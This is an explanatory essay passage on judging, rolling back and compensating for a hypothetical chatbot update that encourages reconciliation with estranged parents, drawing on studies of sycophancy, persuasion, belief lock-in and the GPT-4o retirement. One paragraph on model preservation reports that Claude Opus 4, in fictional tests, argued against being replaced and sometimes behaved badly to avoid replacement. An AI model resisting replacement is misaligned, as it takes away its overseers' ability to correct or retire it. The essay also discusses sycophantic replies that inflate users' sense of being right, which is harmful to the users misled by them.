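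The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans (the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues covers two of them). In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes taken from the forum, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. All participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

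| Participants | What varied besides sycophancy | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804, imagined dispute | A warm or a machine-like style | up 2.04 | down 1.45 |
| 801, imagined dispute | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | up 1.53 | down 1.03 |
| 800, eight-turn chat about a real conflict | Nothing | up 1.04 | down 0.49 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but neither the supposed source nor the style of the reply significantly changed these effects.

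A company could cite these results in favour of the reconciliation update, because they suggest that models have been making people less willing to reconcile. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, and nobody knows how many participants went on to apologise. They also had no neutral group, so part of the difference may be because the disapproving replies made people more willing to repair the relationship. Finally, they treated willingness to repair as good, which is reasonable for the fairly minor conflicts they studied, but a woman whose father beat her may need to be less willing to go back.

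The researchers left out a neutral reply because they had found that people often read one as approval. A user who gets a calm list of options with "a complete break" at the top may likewise think that the model agrees with her. The company should therefore ask people in both groups what they thought the model was recommending.

Models can also change users' opinions without being asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI writing assistant set up to suggest text for one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their own opinions had shifted toward it. An update to how a model drafts letters to parents might therefore change what users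 think about parents, even if the model's advice stays the same.

The largest persuasion experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models persuaded almost 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. About two fifths of the persuasive effect remained a month later. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read messages on public policy. So telling users that an AI wrote a message may be honest, but it won't protect their judgement.

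Persuasion doesn't always distort people's views. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Most people would call that an improvement, because the model gave them good reasons. But nobody can check whether a daughter should forgive her father in the way the researchers could check whether a conspiracy theory was true.

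A company can partly separate persuasion from learning by asking everyone in its trial to judge the same few stories about invented families, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Suppose that 66 per cent of the encouraged group and 60 per cent of the other group say that things turned out well in their own family. If the encouraged group also rates the invented families 5 points more favourably, most of its 6-point lead probably reflects a change in its standards. People can't have learned this from the results of calling a parent if their standards shifted by the day after the conversation, before anyone had called. If the shift comes months later, mainly among people who did call, it may be the kind of learning that Dewey hoped for.

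### Ranking the evidence

A company will have several kinds of evidence about whether an update was a moral improvement, and the easiest to collect are usually the least informative. The list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. *Usage and ratings* show whether people like the answers. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for more. As OpenAI learned from GPT-4o, a worse model can win on both counts.

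2. *Complaints* show that a kind of harm exists, and one credible complaint is enough to justify an investigation. They are a poor guide to how common it is. People in danger may be unable to complain, and a user who doesn't know that the advice has changed may blame herself, while an organised campaign can produce thousands of messages in a day.

3. *Surveys before and after* the release can cover people who never use the model, such as parents. They show whether opinion has moved, but not why. Even with a comparison group, a rise in support for reconciliation shows only that the advice was persuasive.

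4. *Measured harms*, such as assaults or having to leave home in fear, depend much less on what people think of the advice. The company can count benefits in the same way, for example visits that both sides wanted to repeat. But somebody has to choose what to count, and a father's loneliness is easier to overlook than a broken arm.

5. *The verdict of those who bear the costs* shows how much the harms matter, which a count can't. A person who went back to a violent home can explain that the worst part was believing that an impartial adviser had told her to. Following Anderson, the company should give such testimony more weight than the approval of the satisfied majority, and much more than its own staff's opinion. Those who were hurt still can't say how things went for everyone else.

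6. *Endorsement that persists* is the best evidence available. The company tells people what it changed and why, shows them the answer they would otherwise have got, and asks them to stop using the model for, say, three months. If they still think the advice was good for them, neither ignorance of the change nor daily flattery can explain their approval.

Even the last kind has faults. Some persuasion outlasts three months. People willing to give up a chatbot may differ from those who aren't, and someone who has sold her flat and moved in with her mother has a strong motive to believe she was right. The company should therefore ask people who got the list the same questions, since some of them will also be defending choices they can't undo. It should also deliberately recruit people from violent homes.

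### One mixed result, judged from five moral outlooks

Suppose the trial had 78,000 people in each group, everyone answered the follow-up questions, and one person in twenty came from a violent home. These figures are invented, but they match the rates used earlier.

| | List of options | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the answer | 70 per cent | 76 per cent |
| In touch with the parent six months later | 40 per cent | 42 per cent |
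| Serious harm among people from violent homes | 60 of 3,900 | 99 of 3,900 |
| Serious harm among everyone else | 18 of 74,100 | 18 of 74,100 |

So satisfaction went up, 1,560 more people were in touch with a parent, and 39 more came to serious harm, all of them from violent homes. A product team that looked only at averages would see two successes and an increase in harm of 1 in 2,000, but for people from violent homes the increase was 1 in 100.

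The therapist would accept the change if it hurt no more than 1 in 500 people, and the refuge worker if it hurt no more than 1 in 5,000. The result falls between these limits, so the therapist still supports the change and the refuge worker still opposes it. Other people will disagree for reasons deeper than a difference in limits.

| Outlook | Verdict | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
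| A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being | For the update only if 40 renewed contacts do more good than one serious harm does damage | How many people are glad of the contact, and how their parents are doing |
| Someone who puts the relief of suffering first, as Popper did | Probably against | Evidence that estrangement causes misery on a similar scale |
| A contractualist, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the policy | Against, because a person who faces an extra 1-in-100 risk of serious harm has a stronger complaint than one who misses a reconciliation | A version that removes most of that risk |
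| A defender of autonomy | Against, even if nobody had come to harm, because the model is pushing people in a decision that belongs to them | Evidence that fully informed users want the push |
| A believer in family duty | For, with an exception for violent homes | Evidence that the renewed contact is mostly hollow, or soon ends in a worse break |

According to the Stanford entry, Dewey thought that moral evidence comes from three independent sources, none of which automatically overrides the others: what people want on reflection, what others can legitimately demand of them, and what observers praise or blame. In this case, many users may be glad on reflection that they called, but the people who were hurt can demand that the company stop exposing others to the same risk. Observers might admire a friend who asks about someone's father before urging her to call him, and think badly of one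 who urges everybody to call.

Still, none of the five outlooks gives the company a good reason to encourage people to return to violent homes, so the obvious next step is to test a version with the safety question suggested earlier. Suppose that in a second trial of the same size, this version puts 1,400 more people in touch with a parent and is followed by only 4 extra serious harms, or about 1 in 20,000.

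That is well inside the refuge worker's limit, but a difference of 4 could easily be chance, so she could fairly ask for a larger trial before relying on it. The utilitarian now has to argue that 350 renewed contacts outweigh one serious harm, which is much easier. The contractualist may accept the remaining risk as similar to that of ordinary advice from a friend, and the believer in family duty loses very little.

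The defender of autonomy still objects, so the company tries a third version that asks users whether they would like to hear the case for getting back in touch. Suppose that 45 per cent say yes and that 900 more people end up in contact than with the list. The remaining dispute is now clearly about whether to encourage people who haven't asked for it, which produces 500 more renewed contacts than offering encouragement does.

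The company can't identify those 500 people, because it can't know who would have called anyway. But months later, after telling people what it did, it can compare how many in each group are glad of how things turned out. If clearly more are glad in the group that got the push, some defenders of autonomy will accept the push, especially those who value free choice because people usually know what is good for them. If no more are glad, or if many resent the push, some believers in family duty may settle for the offer. Others on both sides won't change their minds, because they think a company shouldn't push people even towards something they will be grateful for, or that a child owes a parent a call whether or not it makes anyone happier.

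## Stopping and reversing a change

If the company gives everyone the plain encouragement for a year and then concludes that this was a mistake, it can bring back the list of options. A *rollback*, which replaces a released model version with an earlier one, can be as quick as OpenAI's was in April 2025, but it reverses only the software, not the changes the update has already made to people's lives and to the opinions of those around them.

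### Software, lives and norms

Restoring the software is the easy part of reversing a change. If the company kept the old version, a woman who asks about her father the next morning gets the list again.

Reversing the change doesn't return the people who asked during the year to where they were. On the invented figures used earlier, about 1.25 million of them made a different decision because of the encouragement, and there were about 31,000 extra cases of serious harm. Someone who gave up her flat to live with her mother may have nowhere else to go. Someone who only made a few phone calls to her father can stop, but if he thought they had made up, he loses his daughter a second time.

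Reversing the change may not reverse its effect on users' moral views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, the participants discussed the dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based model leaned more towards rules than the other group, by 0.90 standard deviations. At the final judgment, the gap was still 0.53. The gap in leaning towards consequences shrank less, from 0.98 to 0.73.

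The participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, and two weeks is too short to show whether the influence would last a year. Still, much of the model's influence remained after they stopped talking to it.

Shared norms are even harder to reverse. Suppose that approval of adults who cut off a parent fell from 50 to 45 per cent during the year, including among people who never used the model. The company could try to raise approval again by having the model encourage distance from parents for a while, but that would be another value change, made with no more consent than the first. It would do better to publish what it learned about the harm and let people reconsider for themselves.

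### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who have come to rely on it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began removing older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson said that GPT-5 would replace them all so that users didn't have to pick a model for each task. Willison (2025) noted that people lost the old models as soon as their accounts got GPT-5, with no transition period.

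Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving most users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in their custom GPTs until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

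OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure is also a poor measure of how many people wanted to use GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which summarises a *Wired* report, counted more than 20,000 signatures on a petition to keep GPT-4o. In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that a campaign to save the model was still going eight months after its retirement. Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o outside ChatGPT, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this access will end on 14 January 2027.

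Two studies of the protest show what people felt they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) finds signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 402 of 1,482 posts. Other users had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and some said the removal hurt their business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,400 posts by subject. Roughly 8,500 were about experiences with GPT-4o, and roughly 8,800 were about OpenAI's response and whether users trusted the company.

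These posts come from people upset enough to write them, so they can't show how many users suffered or how badly. They do suggest that how a company withdraws a model matters as well as the loss itself. OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger in August 2025 by leaving the old models in the menu for a few months.

The protest also doesn't show that GPT-4o was good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem in its own right. If so, a harmful model might attract more passionate defenders than a harmless one. Even when a company is right to withdraw such a model, it can still owe its users time and help.

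### How a value becomes entrenched

According to Collingridge's control dilemma, a technology gets harder to change as people adapt to it. With a chatbot's values, this adaptation can begin with habit. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chats by 7,955 users. People settled into their ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions, and wordings from their earliest chats were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again.

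Zhu and colleagues studied phrasing, not moral advice, and they don't claim to have shown causes. But if reliance on a model's advice works similarly, a company has the best chance of reducing it when people are switching models anyway.

Users' attachment to a model makes a change harder to reverse because it gives them a reason to fight the reversal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that it is effectively too late to regulate a model's behaviour once attachment to it has spread. Users' feedback can also carry an old model's traits into new ones. OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

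Businesses may also have a financial interest in keeping a change. Suppose a family mediation service builds its website on the model, which suggests a first letter to the parent. If the AI company restores the list, fewer visitors write letters, and the service loses customers. OpenAI has acknowledged this kind of dependence in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which offers organisations older models for a limited period if their workflows rely on them.

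Finally, the model's answers can become training data. During the year, users post its advice on forums and give a thumbs-up to answers that match what they have come to believe. If the company trains its next model on those posts and ratings, that model may encourage reconciliation even though nobody asked it to.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop can fix a whole population's beliefs in place. A model learns what people think and repeats it to them. They become more confident because they take the model for an independent source, and the next model learns from their greater confidence. Qiu and colleagues call the result *lock-in*, a state in which some beliefs or values dominate for good and the alternatives fade away.

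Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone is then sure to be wrong in the long run if:

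(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For each unit of confidence the AI has, each of the N − 1 people takes on λ₂ units and passes λ₁ of that back, so the AI receives (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ units. If this product is more than one, confidence grows exponentially from repetition alone. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect and early errors become permanent. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. If the product is less than one, everyone eventually finds the right answer.

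Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the formula that a billion users make lock-in almost certain, because people trust a source less as the group behind it grows. A poll of five million strangers, for example, may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out the AI's own sources of knowledge and conversations between people. And it assumes there is a right answer, which may not exist for the question of whether to forgive a parent.

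They then simulated 100 agents, each played by a small language model, with opinions on a topic from r/changemyview. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions were varied at the start but ended up close together near one extreme. However, the agents were programs instructed to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence.

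The third test used about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations by 167,000 people over a year. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. At all three version changes they could test, the trend turned downwards. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

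Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks, and they can ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions. Zhu and colleagues found more experimentation after a switch of model in the same collection of chats, although they looked at wording rather than ideas.

Later work has tested parts of the loop. Lyu and colleagues' experiment supports the step from model to person. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the step from one model to the next. They gave a model a trait, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and had it write text. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text and repeated the cycle. The trait usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a rough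 stand-in for web pages, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

But traits often grew to an extreme when the researchers kept training the same model, cycle after cycle, to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model.

The experiments used fairly small models and no human users, so they don't test the whole loop. For the reconciliation update, the encouragement seems more likely to survive unnoticed in later models than to keep growing. A company can reduce that danger by training each new version from a copy that never had the update and leaving out chats and ratings from the year the update was live.

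### Preparing to stop

Most of the preparation for reversing a change has to happen before release, and the first step is to save the old version. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model again without them.

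Anthropic's reasons include the interests of users and researchers, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences, and safety. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no other way to avoid replacement.

A company can keep a retired model's weights without letting anyone use the model. Anthropic says it still retires models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the promise to keep the weights but says practical access to old models is still missing. Anthropic has since made one exception. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept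 it available to paying users, and doesn't promise the same for other models.

In October 2026, a #keep4o campaigner proposed instead that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that people could run the model themselves. That would protect users from losing a model they love, but it would also make a bad change in the model's values permanent, because nobody can recall published weights.

For the reconciliation update, the company should keep the old system prompt and weights, and practise restoring them together before release. That way, if restoring them takes a week, it will find out before anyone is in danger.

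Kroes points out that being able to stop is one of the main attractions of treating a new technology as an experiment. Van de Poel's conditions require the company to make someone responsible for stopping the update. That person should have a deputy for nights and holidays, and a salary that doesn't depend on the launch. She should be able to stop the update without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop does little harm while the old version still works. Restarting should require a second person's agreement, so that a product team can't get its way by wearing her down.

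How much notice to give depends on why the company is withdrawing something. At 600 extra serious harms a week, a month's notice before ending the encouragement would lead to about 2,600 more, so the company should stop first and explain afterwards. Several months' notice would be reasonable for a harmless model that people have built their lives or businesses around. In its latest case, OpenAI gave about a month's notice, announcing on 10 November that it would retire two voice modes on 11 December, according to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026).

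Even an urgent stop needn't be abrupt for people in the middle of something. A man might have been writing to his mother every Sunday with the model's help. If the model suddenly answers him with a neutral list, he may think it has noticed something wrong with her. The model could instead tell him that the company has changed its general advice, that this isn't a judgement about his mother, and that it can still help with the letters if he wants to continue.

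### Compensation

Because the company can't trace an injury to one answer, it can't meet van de Poel's condition on compensation by judging each case separately. In the trial with 78,000 people in each group, 117 people were seriously harmed after the encouragement, about 78 of whom would have been hurt anyway. A court that required each person to prove that the model caused their injury might compensate none of them.

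The company could instead pay everyone a share. The update caused 39 of the 117 cases, or a third of the total, so if full compensation for an injury were $30,000, the company could pay each of the 117 people $10,000. The total would be $1.17 million, the same as fully compensating the 39 people the update harmed. Those 39 would get too little and the others too much, but the company would pay for all the harm it did.

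This works well in a trial with volunteers, because the company knows who they are and can set the money aside in advance. After a general release, the company would have to invite claims, and people would have to describe their injuries to get paid. An independent fund could handle the claims without showing them to the company. The fund should also accept claims from parents, and could give money to refuges and counselling services for the many people who would never come forward.

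The prospect of paying might also make the company more careful. But a company that could easily afford $1.17 million might treat it as a cost of releasing the update, so compensation can't replace the other limits on a trial.

### When the existing values are the harmful ones

Requiring every new value to be reversible unfairly favours the values a model already has. Nobody asked whether the list of options was reversible before ChatGPT began giving users answers like it. Critics of the present advice could fairly say that it does permanent harm too. If 2 per cent of estranged parents die each year, then of the 24,000 people a week who would have stayed in touch if the model had encouraged them, about 480 lose the chance for good within a year.

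The mechanisms that entrench a new value also entrench an old one. People form habits around the list, and some of what they write about it ends up in training data. Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis is mainly about existing beliefs, which the feedback loop returns to people with more confidence than before. A company that waits for perfect reversibility therefore lets the present values become harder to change.

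Some changes also ought to be hard to reverse. The abolition of slavery would have been worth much less if planters could have cancelled it after a bad harvest. Similarly, if a company stops its model from helping violent men find the wives who have left them, it has no reason to make that change easy to undo.

The objection succeeds against a rule that only new values must be reversible, but it doesn't justify releasing the reconciliation update to everyone. When informed people disagree about which of two versions is better, being able to switch between them is valuable, whichever came first. If the model had always encouraged reconciliation and the company now wanted to switch to the list, it should also keep the version that encourages reconciliation, release the change to a small group first, and name someone who can stop it.

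A fair rule would treat both versions alike. For each one, the company should write down which effects can't be undone, how many people they reach, and how sure it is. It should also set a review date for each. It shouldn't leave the list unexamined for two years while requiring a year and a half of trials for the update.

Some extra caution about the new version is still reasonable because the company knows less about it, but that reason weakens as results come in. If a trial shows that an encouraging answer with good safeguards leaves people better off, each month of delay causes preventable harm, and some of the parents will die before the change is made.
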